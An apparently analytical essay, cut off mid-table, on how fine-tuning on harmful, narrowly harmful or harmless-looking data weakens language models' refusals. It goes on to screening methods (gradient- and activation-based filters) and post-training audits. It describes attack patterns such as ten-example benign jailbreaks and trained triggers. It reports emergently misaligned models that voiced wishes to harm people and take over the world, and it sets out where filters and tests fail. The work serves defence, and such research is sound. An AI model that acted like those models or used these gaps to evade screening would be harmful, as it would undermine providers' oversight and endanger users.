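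*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that even harmless training tends to weaken a model's alignment. The first updates may well leave the weights that matter for safety alone, but the curvature of the training problem bends later updates towards them. Under certain conditions, the loss of alignment then grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would make the loss sixteen times as large. This can describe only the early part of training, because harmful response rates cannot exceed 100%. When Qi and colleagues trained for more epochs on Alpaca in 2023, the rate did not necessarily rise further.

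### Data that are harmful in one narrow way

A competent reader can easily reject openly harmful files. Data that are bad only within one specialised subject, such as code with security holes or poor medical advice, are harder to spot. Fine-tuning on such data can cause emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The resulting models produced text expressing a wish to harm people and take over the world.

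Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study's best-known figure, a misaligned answer rate of about 20%, comes from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

For their own test, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code. As a control, they trained the same models on secure code to separate the effect of the security holes from that of fine-tuning on code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings. One opening described someone betraying the speaker's trust. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

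The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on the sentence completions and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. But only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Each has more than 200 billion weights. A few others showed it in one of their two runs.

The misalignment also appeared late. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no statistically significant misalignment after eight updates to its weights, when it had processed about 1,000 examples and learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. This is mildly reassuring about tiny datasets but not conclusive, because training on a thousand different examples may not have the same effect as training on ten examples repeated a hundred times.

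Other research on emergent misalignment also uses thousands of examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses sets of 4,500, each with good and bad answers to the same questions, which is a stricter control than secure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gathers 41 datasets that reportedly cause the effect, 30 of them with matched good and bad answers. It uses only those with at least 4,000 examples, because a weak result from a smaller set could be due to too little data. This cutoff shows what specialists expect from small datasets, but it doesn't measure what ten examples do.

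A provider can't rely on removing some of the bad examples from a larger file of this kind. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of them lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which 20% was removed. A filter that caught one bad example in five could therefore leave the provider with a worse model than no filter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing only the format of the prompts greatly changed how well the data produced misalignment, which a reviewer who judges only content could not predict.

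Still, anyone who knows the subject can recognize narrowly harmful data by reading it. A security engineer can find the vulnerabilities in the code, and a doctor can see that the advice is bad. A provider needs a reader with the right expertise, which is affordable for a ten-line file.

### Ordinary data

Expertise doesn't help a reviewer when nothing is wrong with the examples. This case should worry honest customers most, and the newer results depend heavily on how the provider trains the model.

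Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both in versions with seven or eight billion weights, on random examples from Alpaca. They adjusted either all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. Their 330 test requests came from the benchmark that grew out of the 2023 study, and each figure is the average of two training runs:

| Model and method | Before training | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
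|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

A hundred harmless examples can do nearly as much damage as a hundred harmful ones if training changes every weight. The researchers got similar results with Dolly. To check whether a few unusual examples were responsible, they selected the hundred that conflicted least with the model's safety training, according to a published scoring method. After training on these examples, Llama 3.1 still answered 52.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 76.2% for a random hundred. The unusual examples therefore increased the damage, but it also occurred without them.

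Training an adapter on the same hundred examples did no harm. This result is the relevant one for a service like Microsoft's, which trains adapters. The alarming results came from training all the weights with crude settings, which also damaged the model in ways a customer would notice. Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, while the adapter version stayed at 68.2%.

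Adapters don't guarantee protection, though. One version of Llama 3.1, given extra training on 256 safety examples, refused every harmful request before fine-tuning. Training it on a hundred ordinary examples raised the rate of harmful responses to 24.5%, even with an adapter. The protection also weakens with larger datasets. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapter training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, though less than harmful data did. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that adapter training on Dolly substantially increased harmfulness, including in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest models.

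By contrast, Wang and colleagues trained three models on a cleaned version of Alpaca and saw almost no change on the same standard set of harmful requests. The average score stayed between 1.0 and 1.13 for all three.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran a control that helps explain why harmless answers weaken refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, they trained small Llama and Mistral models with adapters on 14,624 examples from each of Alpaca and Dolly, and the harmful response rate rose substantially in every case. They then kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written. Training on these did much less damage. Since the procedure was otherwise the same, the damage must have come mainly from the original answers being new to the model, in content or in style.

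They also repeated every training run five times, changing only the random numbers. In the most extreme case, the harmful response rate was 73% in one run and 82% in another. Differences of a few points between studies, or between two versions of a customer's model, therefore mean very little.

Wang and colleagues argue, more specifically, that an example's effect depends on the change in behaviour it demands. If the file answers a request that the model would have refused, training pushes the model away from refusing, and it matters little whether the request was dangerous. To test this, they trained on 1,000 harmless examples of this general kind. A safety filter flagged none of them, but the average score rose to between 2.1 and 2.8.

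Honest customers plausibly have files like this. If a clinic's assistant refuses reasonable questions about drug doses, the clinic might fine-tune it on those questions, paired with answers a pharmacist would approve of. If Wang and colleagues are right, that file would carry more risk than a file of the same size about opening hours, although a content filter would treat both the same. Their experiment used 1,000 examples, and the smallest file a provider accepts has ten, so the size of the risk from a file that small is unclear.

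Sound recordings can have the same accidental effect. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, trained adapters for three models that accept spoken questions, using a collection of 6,083 spoken factual questions. In the most striking result, Kimi-Audio's harmful response rate rose from 4.6% to 87.1% after training on about 1,500 recordings, the quarter of the collection whose wording a language model placed closest to harmful prompts. Training on a random quarter raised the rate only to 5.4%. The selected recordings would not have alarmed a listener. One of the questions closest to a harmful prompt by a related measure, based on sound, asked when the polio vaccine was developed.

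The 87% figure calls for some caution because the same model rose only from 14.2% to 26.3% on a second set of harmful requests. Random selections also gave erratic results. A random half of the collection lowered Kimi-Audio's rate to 2.9%, while a random three quarters raised it to 32.7%.

The study controlled well for the type of input by also training on written transcripts of the same questions. Another of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, became more harmful when trained on recordings (from 7.7% to 20.2%) but less harmful when trained on the transcripts (from 7.7% to 2.1%). A provider that only reads transcripts, or only tests a model with typed requests, could therefore miss the damage. The part of each model that processes sound stayed fixed during training, so the change must have happened in the part that writes the answers. A short written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought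 the rate on the first set of requests back to nearly zero in all three models, which is further evidence that fine-tuning had suppressed the refusals without erasing them.

### Data with no visible link to the trait

In the cases so far, the model learns something connected to the examples, even if it is only the habit of answering. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found cases without any visible connection and called the effect subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it generate number sequences. Then they trained a copy of the original model, without that instruction, on about 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. Training on number sequences from a model without the instruction did not have this effect.

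The trait did not generally pass between models with different origins. This suggests that the numbers reflect how one particular set of weights has shifted, rather than containing a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. Training on them shifts a similar set of weights in the same direction. Schreiber and Goldstein cite the same research as evidence that misalignment can also spread this way.

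In principle, this is the worst case for data screening, because nobody could find any sign of owls in the numbers. In practice, it is limited to data written by a closely related model, and the demonstration used a thousand times as many examples as a ten-line file. A dataset that Wang and colleagues based on this idea weakened refusals less than their main dataset did. Nobody seems to have shown that it works with ten examples.

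### Harmless-looking data chosen on purpose

Ten ordinary examples are unlikely to do much damage by accident, at least when training an adapter, but an attacker can look for ten unusual examples that would.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor their GPT-4 judge flagged, and the model's harmful response rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. This particular result was fragile. When Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2, a trivial change to the training data cut the rate from 78% to 8%, and a newer AI judge identified the examples' purpose.

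Two later findings are harder to dismiss. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, showed on OpenAI's fine-tuning service that examples which each look harmless can together produce harmful behaviour, so a check that judges each example separately can miss the danger. Xie and colleagues found that training on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs can remove a model's refusals. Harmful response rates were between 92% and 98% across ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

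A provider's main advantage with a tiny dataset is that it can read every example carefully, but if each one is harmless in itself, even a careful reading of all ten lines may not reveal that the file is dangerous. Researchers have responded with methods that score examples by their likely effect on the model instead of their content.

### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

Many of these experiments used small open models without the filters that commercial services use. A sceptic could also argue that screening by hosted services hardly matters, because anyone who wants a model without refusals can download a model and train it themselves.

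The point about commercial services is somewhat persuasive for accidental harm. Ordinary data does the most damage when all the weights are trained, and a service that trains adapters on a hundred ordinary examples will probably do little damage. Fraser and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which suggested that the company had working guardrails. But Xie and colleagues measured a harmful response rate of 36.5% for GPT-4o-mini after training on Alpaca. The two studies used different test requests and different ways of judging the answers, which may explain the disagreement, and neither result comes from a very small dataset.

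For deliberate misuse, the record of commercial services is worse. The original ten-example result came from OpenAI's API, as did the finding by Davies and colleagues and the eight harmful models that Egler and colleagues trained to test their auditing agent. Xie and colleagues report 98.5% for GPT-4.1 after openly harmful training, and because GPT-4.1's weights are not public, OpenAI's service must have accepted the data. Some of these gaps may have closed since. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and customers' recent complaints about blocked files suggest that screening has become stricter.

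The sceptic has a stronger case about what harmful response rates mean. These rates measure the model alone, and a deployed service could stop some of the harm by also filtering requests and answers. A model that no longer refuses may also not help a criminal much. Fraser and colleagues measured how toxic their models' answers were when the models complied with requests for hate speech. After fine-tuning, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average. Llama complied more often, but the toxicity of its answers hardly changed. One of Llama's answers counted as complying even though it was essentially harmless.

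Attackers do have an easier route, which is to fine-tune an open model. Fraser and colleagues describe earlier research in which Llama 2 models, including the largest, went from refusing 100% of unsafe requests to refusing about 1% after cheap adapter training on openly harmful data. If an open model is good enough for the attacker's purpose, blocking their ten-line file prevents very little. This argument weakens as the hosted model's advantage over open ones grows, because fine-tuning it then gives the attacker something unavailable elsewhere, and the argument fails completely for a dangerous task that only the hosted model can do.

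The fact that someone could download Llama instead also has no bearing on customers who mean well. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high school students and trusts the original safety training to survive. If the safety training doesn't survive, the students get the harmful answers.

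## Can screening by likely effect catch what content filters miss?

Before fine-tuning a model for a school tutoring company, a provider could try to predict whether the company's examples will weaken the model's refusals. Reading the examples is not a reliable way to predict this. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning researchers datasets of about 150 examples. The researchers picked out a side effect of training in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading AI model. Several newer methods instead calculate the likely effect from the model's weights or activations.

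### Scoring the change instead of the text

The gradient of the loss on an example shows how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. Two examples with nothing in common as text can move the weights in nearly the same direction, so a provider can compute the update an ordinary-looking example would cause and compare it with an update known to make the model less safe.

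In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson found that 100 harmless examples chosen by their gradients could raise a model's harmful response rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 chosen at random. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used the same idea for defence. They took Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of known unsafe answers. For comparison, they had a language model grade every example's content against a detailed safety rubric and removed the worst 20%.

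They then trained three small models on each version and attacked them with harmful requests that software had modified to get past refusals. For a Qwen model, the attack succeeded 47.7% of the time after training on all the data, 47.3% after filtering by content and 37.0% after filtering by gradient. Llama and Olmo models showed similar gaps. Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text, so there was little for the content judge to find.

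### GradShield

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, start from an exact definition of the harm that a single example *x* does:

harm(*x*) = Safety(model trained without *x*) − Safety(model trained with *x*)

Safety is the model's average score on a test with harmful requests. If leaving out *x* produces a safer model, the harm is positive. Calculating this for every line of a 1,000-line file would take at least 1,001 training runs, so GradShield uses an approximation:

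score(*x*) = g(∇L(θ₀, *x*)) · ∇S(θ₀, *p*)

Here θ₀ stands for the model's weights before fine-tuning, and L(θ₀, *x*) is the loss on the customer's example. The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights, and g is the rescaling that training software applies to a gradient before using it. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. S is a simple stand-in for safety, measured on one harmful request *p*:

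S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the raw number that a model assigns to a possible next word before converting it to a probability. Refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant answers often begin with "Sure", so S falls as the model becomes more likely to comply.

Training on *x* once moves the weights by −η × g(∇L), where the learning rate η sets the size of each adjustment. S therefore changes by about −η × score(*x*), so a high score predicts weaker refusals. Hu and colleagues prove that such scores, averaged over the weights the model passes through in training, approximate the exact harm with an error on the order of nη², where n is the number of adjustments. In practice they use only the starting weights and a single harmful request. Scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others, so the choice of request mattered little.

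GradShield first trains a model on the whole file and tests the result. If the model passes, the provider releases it. If it fails, the software scores every example, removes those above a cutoff, retrains the original model on the rest and tests again, adjusting the cutoff if necessary. If no cutoff produces a safe and useful model, the provider rejects the job. GradShield is a way to repair a job that has failed a post-training check, so it depends on that check being reliable. Hu and colleagues exclude attacks that hide the behaviour from the test, such as those where it appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger.

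In the main experiments, they trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Two of the harmful sets were openly harmful. The third consisted of harmless-looking examples like those Qi and colleagues used in 2023. The figures below are the share of 100 harmful requests that the model answered without a standard refusal phrase:

| Filter | Open harm (LAT-Harmful) | Open harm (Anthropic red-teaming) | Implicit harm |
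|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's content filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Hu and colleagues' comparison of the implicit examples with the red-teaming set is uneven. They point out that the implicit examples did far more damage, 75% against 16%, but they trained on those examples for five epochs instead of three and at three times the learning rate. The other openly harmful set reached 98% under the gentler settings.

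Hu and colleagues also conclude that content filters are less effective against implicit harm, but this is true of only one of the two filters they tested. Llama Guard did much worse on the implicit examples, although its 53% is the average of five runs that varied widely. OpenAI's tool did better on the implicit examples than on either open set. That is odd, because they also report that the tool's scores completely failed to separate the implicit examples from harmless ones.

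GradShield's own results are strong in all three columns. The filter reduced usefulness only slightly, which Hu and colleagues measured by how well the model did the customer's task. Summary quality was the same as without a filter. On four other tasks, including news classification and school mathematics, the largest loss was three percentage points, and harmful response rates after filtering were between 0% and 5%.

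### DataShield

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use activations rather than gradients in *DataShield*. Like Guo and colleagues, they found that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but are more likely to comply with them, so DataShield looks for examples that would increase compliance.

It first needs a direction inside the model that represents compliance. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal. Let h(*x*, *y*) be the model's activations at one layer, averaged over the words of answer *y* to request *x*. The compliance direction is

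*v* = average of h(*x*, compliant answer) − average of h(*x*, refusal)

Every layer has its own *v*, and some separate the two kinds of answer better than others. To choose a layer, DataShield calculates

separation = *v*ᵀB*v* / *v*ᵀ(B + W)*v*

The table B describes how far apart the two groups of activations are, and W describes the spread within each group. The symbol ᵀ indicates that a table is multiplied by a direction on both sides. A value near 1 means nearly all the variation along *v* is between compliant answers and refusals. The best layer was the 14th in two Llama models and the 19th in Qwen2.5.

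At that layer, DataShield scores each of the customer's examples:

shift(*x*) = (h(*x*, *y*′) − h(*x*, *y*)) · *v̂*

Here *y*′ is the answer in the customer's file, *y* is the model's own answer to the same request, and *v̂* is *v* rescaled to length 1. The score measures how much further the customer's answer lies along the compliance direction than the model's own answer does. To save time, Zhang and colleagues replace h(*x*, *y*) with the activations at the end of the request, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor, compared with three and a half hours for the 2024 gradient method.

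In the main filtering test, they drew 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained adapters on the rest. These are the harmful response rates on one of their three sets of requests, along with those for LARF, an earlier activation-based method that was the closest competitor:

| Model and data | Before training | No filter | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
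| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 52.3% | 51.3% |

The unfiltered result for Qwen2.5 on Dolly is doubtful, because the paper gives the same three rates for a different method on Llama 3. Even so, DataShield reduced the damage every time, but the models trained on Dolly still answered about half of the harmful requests, far more than before training.

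A comparison with Llama Guard, a content filter, is better evidence for scoring by effect. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated least likely to be unsafe. The harmful response rate was 66.8%, compared with 37.0% for 1,000 random examples and 2.0% for the 1,000 with the lowest DataShield scores. Llama Guard's selection also led to a higher rate than random selection for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

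Filtering removed 2,000 of every 10,000 examples, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how well the filtered models performed ordinary tasks. Some customers would lose more than others. Brainstorming and open-ended questions were common among the high-scoring examples, while classification and extracting facts from a passage were common among the low-scoring ones. A firm building a conversational assistant would therefore lose much of what it wanted to teach the model.

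### How an innocuous answer can score high

One high-scoring Dolly example is a request for views on parenting. The answer is a personal reflection on kisses, silly faces and losing one's temper, and it contains nothing a content filter would flag.

To see how this can happen, suppose a model has only two activations per layer, instead of thousands, and they average (4, 3) for compliant answers to harmful requests and (0, 0) for refusals. Then *v* = (4, 3), its length is √(16 + 9) = 5, and *v̂* = (0.8, 0.6).

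The model's own answer to a question about parenting would be a cautious statement that it has no personal views, with activations of (1, 1). The answer in the file opens with an opinion and has activations of (4, 2). The difference is (3, 1), so the shift is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0.

A moderation team's example might pair a request containing a violent threat with the answer "violent". If the model would already have given that label, its own answer and the example's answer have the same activations, so the shift is 0. A content filter would rank this example and the previous one in the opposite order.

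In this invented model, the activations for answering freely overlap with those for answering a harmful request, so training on the parenting answer would encourage both. The answer would score 3.0 whether a parenting magazine uploaded it for its charm or an attacker uploaded it to weaken refusals. A high score therefore indicates the likely effect of training but not the uploader's motive. A fraudster's dataset could also score low, since examples that politely imitate a bank may leave the model's refusals intact.

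### Persona vectors and other kinds of harm

DataShield's subtraction closely follows persona vectors, an earlier method that Anthropic published in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as flattery or malice. The screening score is the same as DataShield's, except that the trait's vector replaces the compliance direction, so a provider could use it to look for changes other than weaker refusals.

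*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes one way to build such vectors. An AI model writes five pairs of instructions for each trait, with one instruction in each pair telling a model to show the trait and the other to do the reverse. The model under study answers 240 questions under every instruction, which gives 2,400 answers. The vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of instruction, after some filtering.

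Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared persona vectors with slower gradient methods in *Concept Influence*. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on four datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half examples that were bad in some narrow way. Persona vectors were competitive with the gradient methods when the bad examples were closely related to the trait, as poor medical advice is to malice, but much less reliable when the connection was distant, as between mathematical mistakes and malice. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with persona vectors and 1,161 seconds with a standard gradient method. Kowal and colleagues also show mathematically that the persona score is a simplified form of a gradient score, which helps explain why it is faster but less reliable when the connection is distant.

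Gradients may reveal a more distant connection, but the evidence so far relies on data that a provider screening a new file would not yet have. Reddy and colleagues tried to separate examples of insecure code from matched examples of secure code by comparing them with harmful answers from a model that had already trained on the insecure code. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random bad item scores above a random good one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

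The methods also flag different kinds of data as risky. Zhang and colleagues found that high-scoring answers in Dolly tended to be long. In six of the 11 main parts of Tulu 3, the examples that Reddy and colleagues removed were clearly shorter than those they kept. Differences between the datasets may explain some of this, but Kowal and colleagues found that, on the same data, activation-based scores agreed better with one another than with standard gradient scores. The customers a provider flags therefore depend partly on the method it chooses.

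### What changes with ten examples

All of these filtering experiments used at least a thousand examples. With a ten-line file, the first problem is the cutoff. GradShield sets its cutoff from the file's own scores. If they look like a single group, it removes examples more than two standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie that far above their average, so this rule could never remove more than two lines out of ten, even if five were harmful.

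If the scores look like two groups, GradShield places the cutoff between them. This requires estimating five quantities, which is hard with only ten scores, and it works only if the file contains enough harmless examples to form a group. When Hu and colleagues made 90% of a 1,000-example file harmful, the first round of filtering lowered the harmful response rate only from 97% to 95%, and a second round lowered it to 25%. If all ten examples in a file are harmful, no cutoff would help. GradShield should then reject the job after repeated failures, which is the right result but doesn't come from the scores.

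DataShield has the opposite problem. It removes a fixed share of each file, so it would remove two lines from every ten-line file, including Microsoft's Clippy example. A provider could instead use scores from past customers' files to set one cutoff for everyone. Hu and colleagues doubt that a fixed cutoff can suit datasets that vary so much, and none of these studies measures how many legitimate ten-line files such a cutoff would flag.

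Hu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 on single examples. S, the stand-in for safety, dropped significantly after one harmful example and stayed fairly stable after a harmless one, so the signal exists even with a single example.

The approximation may also be more accurate for a short job. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that gradient filtering captures only the start of training and misses the later drift. Five epochs on ten lines take at most 50 updates, compared with about 410 in GradShield's main experiment, so there is less time for drift. But a customer who can raise the learning rate could cancel this advantage, because the approximation's error grows with the square of the learning rate.

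### Removing lines from a tiny file

Removing examples makes sense when thousands remain. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on only the 5% of a public conversation dataset that a simplified persona score ranked safest, and it followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset. The examples in that dataset mostly taught the same general skill, but each line in a customer's ten-line file may be the only example of some format or rule. Removing one line would also put the file below OpenAI's and Microsoft's minimum.

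If the ten lines share a template, removing the worst two may not help either, because the model would learn the same thing from the other eight. Rankings can also be wrong. Guo and colleagues repeated their test of low-conflict examples with a second scoring method. When they trained all the weights of one version of Llama 3.1 on the hundred examples chosen this way, the model gave harmful responses 70.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a random hundred. For a tiny file, a provider would do better to judge the file as a whole and use the scores to show a reviewer which lines to read first.

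### Examples that act together

Judging the whole file means combining the scores, and simply adding them up can mislead. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs of examples. If *f* measures the model's harmfulness and δᵢ is the change in the weights caused by example *i*, their estimate can be written as

change in *f* ≈ Σᵢ ∇*f* · δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHδⱼ

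The first sum adds the separate effects, as adding GradShield scores would. The second sum covers every pair of examples, and H is a table describing how the gradient of *f* changes as the weights change.

Scoring each example separately and adding up the scores would miss harm that arises only when examples are combined. Consider a hypothetical model with two weights, both starting at 0, whose harmfulness is their product. One example raises the first weight to 1, and another raises the second weight to 1. Either example alone leaves the product at 0, so each gets a score of 0, but together they raise it to 1. Davies and colleagues demonstrated this kind of combined effect on OpenAI's service.

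With near-copies, the sum instead exaggerates the combined effect, because once a model has learned from one, the next adds little. The exact leave-one-out definition also fails on near-copies. If a file has ten copies of a harmful example, removing one changes almost nothing because nine remain, so every copy looks harmless. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation (2022)*, a survey, notes that related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. GradShield's practical score avoids this problem by scoring each example against the original model, before any copy has had an effect.

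According to *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), research from 2019 found that summed scores can rank groups of examples well but still be far off about the size of their effects. A good ranking is enough for choosing which part of a large dataset to remove. But a provider screening a single ten-line file has nothing to rank it against, and needs to know the size of its effect.

A provider can measure the effect of a file this small by training on it. Predicting the effect is attractive mainly because retraining on large datasets takes a lot of compute, but training on ten lines takes almost none. An exact leave-one-out calculation would need only 11 runs, one with the full file and ten with a different line left out each time. Testing the 11 models would take more compute than training them, and small differences between them could be due to chance, as in Fraser and colleagues' repeated runs.

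Scores would still be useful after a model fails its test, because they point to particular lines. A clinic that learned which of its ten answers probably weakened the refusals most could rewrite those answers and try again.

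## Do tests of the finished model work better than reading the data?

Testing the finished model measures the effect of a file directly, including effects that nobody would expect from reading it. But it shows only how the model answers the testers' questions, and the customer may ask different ones. In the most detailed comparison so far, an AI auditor that questioned the finished models without seeing the training data did little better than chance. It did much better when it could read the data and use it to choose its questions.

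### How much a clean result proves

The simplest post-training check sends the same list of harmful requests to every fine-tuned model and counts how many it answers. One widely used list, HEx-PHI, began as the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues compiled for their 2023 experiments. If a model fails on a proportion *p* of requests like these, and the failures are independent, then

chance of at least one failure in *n* requests = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

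A model that gives harmful answers to 0.5% of harmful requests has about a 19% chance of giving none in a test of 330. At a rate of 0.9%, the chance is about 5%, so testers who see no harmful answers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.9%. At that rate, 10,000 harmful requests would produce about 90 harmful answers.

A longer test without a failure lowers the upper limit on the failure rate, to about 0.03% after 10,000 requests. But the limit applies only to the kinds of requests tested. Ten thousand questions about weapons and fraud won't expose a model that misbehaves only when it discusses medicine.

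Perfect scores are unusual anyway, because the original models also answer some of the requests. In audit reports published by Egler and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33% of the requests before any fine-tuning and to 7.33% after training on 1,000 examples from Alpaca. These percentages correspond to 16 and 22 answers out of 300, the number of requests in the version of HEx-PHI used by *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten-example training sets. If the answers are independent, the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of about two points, so it could easily be due to chance. To detect a rise that small four times out of five, testers would need about 2,300 answers from each model.

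### Unstable scores

The same model can also get different scores on the same test. Fraser and colleagues studied this with 150 checkpoints of small Llama and Mistral models, saved after each epoch of repeated training runs. Their test had 440 requests in 44 categories, from insults to unqualified legal advice, and an AI judge decided whether each answer complied.

The same model's score varied across five runs of the whole test, because models choose their words partly at random. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one example, a model scolded the user for requesting an insult aimed at Asian students, but wrote a racist attack when it received the same request again.

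A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses its words, and testers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero. But customers may use a higher setting, and the Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting available to users.

Retraining on the same file adds more variation, as in their case where the harmful response rate was either 73% or 82%. This matters to a provider with a fixed pass mark, because customers whose models fail can try again. If a borderline model has a 30% chance of passing, a customer who trains and submits it three times has a 66% chance of at least one pass. Averaging the scores from several test runs would reduce the variation from testing but not from training. Repeat tests need not take long. In one job log from OpenAI's service that Fraser and colleagues reproduce,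 the company's safety evaluation took about 13 minutes.

The score also depends on who judges the answers. Yoon and colleagues asked two people to label 288 answers as harmful or harmless, and the two agreed on only 76%. The AI judge agreed with one person on 81% and with the other on 82%. A model close to the pass mark could therefore pass with one reasonable judge and fail with another.

Each of the 150 checkpoints was trained on 14,624 examples. A ten-line file might produce more or less variation, but no one seems to have published a measurement.

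### Behaviour that the test never triggers

The formula above assumes that every request has some chance of exposing the problem. If the behaviour needs a trigger and none of the requests contains it, that chance is zero, and a longer test doesn't help.

An attacker can train a trigger into a model on purpose, but triggers can also arise by accident. *Conditional misalignment* tested versions of GPT-4o trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On a standard set of questions, fewer than 0.4% of their answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the same questions came with an instruction to format each answer like a piece of code, the misaligned share rose to 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%.

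In another experiment from the same paper, the training data consisted of recipes. A fifth of them were for fish dishes, and those contained poison. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Someone who had read the recipes would probably think to ask about fish, but someone with only a standard list of harmful requests would not, and would have approved the model.

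### An auditor with access to the data and the models

Egler and colleagues tested how much it helps to combine reading and testing. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with instructions to investigate a fine-tuning job and rate its risk from 0 to 10. Depending on the experiment, it could use some or all of these tools:

- view single lines of the training file
- get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model
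- put the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model
- run HEx-PHI as it stands
- run HEx-PHI with the requests adapted to the job, for example by adding an instruction from the training file
- write and run its own programs

The auditor chose which available tools to use and in what order. The researchers then set a cutoff and counted every score at or above it as a flag.

Two of the eight harmful jobs trained a model to stop refusing when it received a particular instruction, and two others taught it a secret code in which it would answer harmful requests. One job hid ten attack lines in an ordinary file. Two used insecure code, one of them with a trigger. The last used number sequences from a misaligned model, similar to those in the owl experiment.

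The five benign jobs used Alpaca, HelpSteer, protein sequences paired with diseases, Kashmiri texts, and the insecure code with an educational context. With each combination of tools, the researchers audited every job 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of benign ones.

### Why reading the data improves the tests

The published audit reports include harmful response rates for most of the harmful models. Some reports compare ordinary requests with requests that the auditor had adapted to the training data, which is a form of elicitation, the choice of test inputs that bring out a behaviour if it is there:

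| Kind of harmful job | Training examples | Ordinary requests | Adapted requests |
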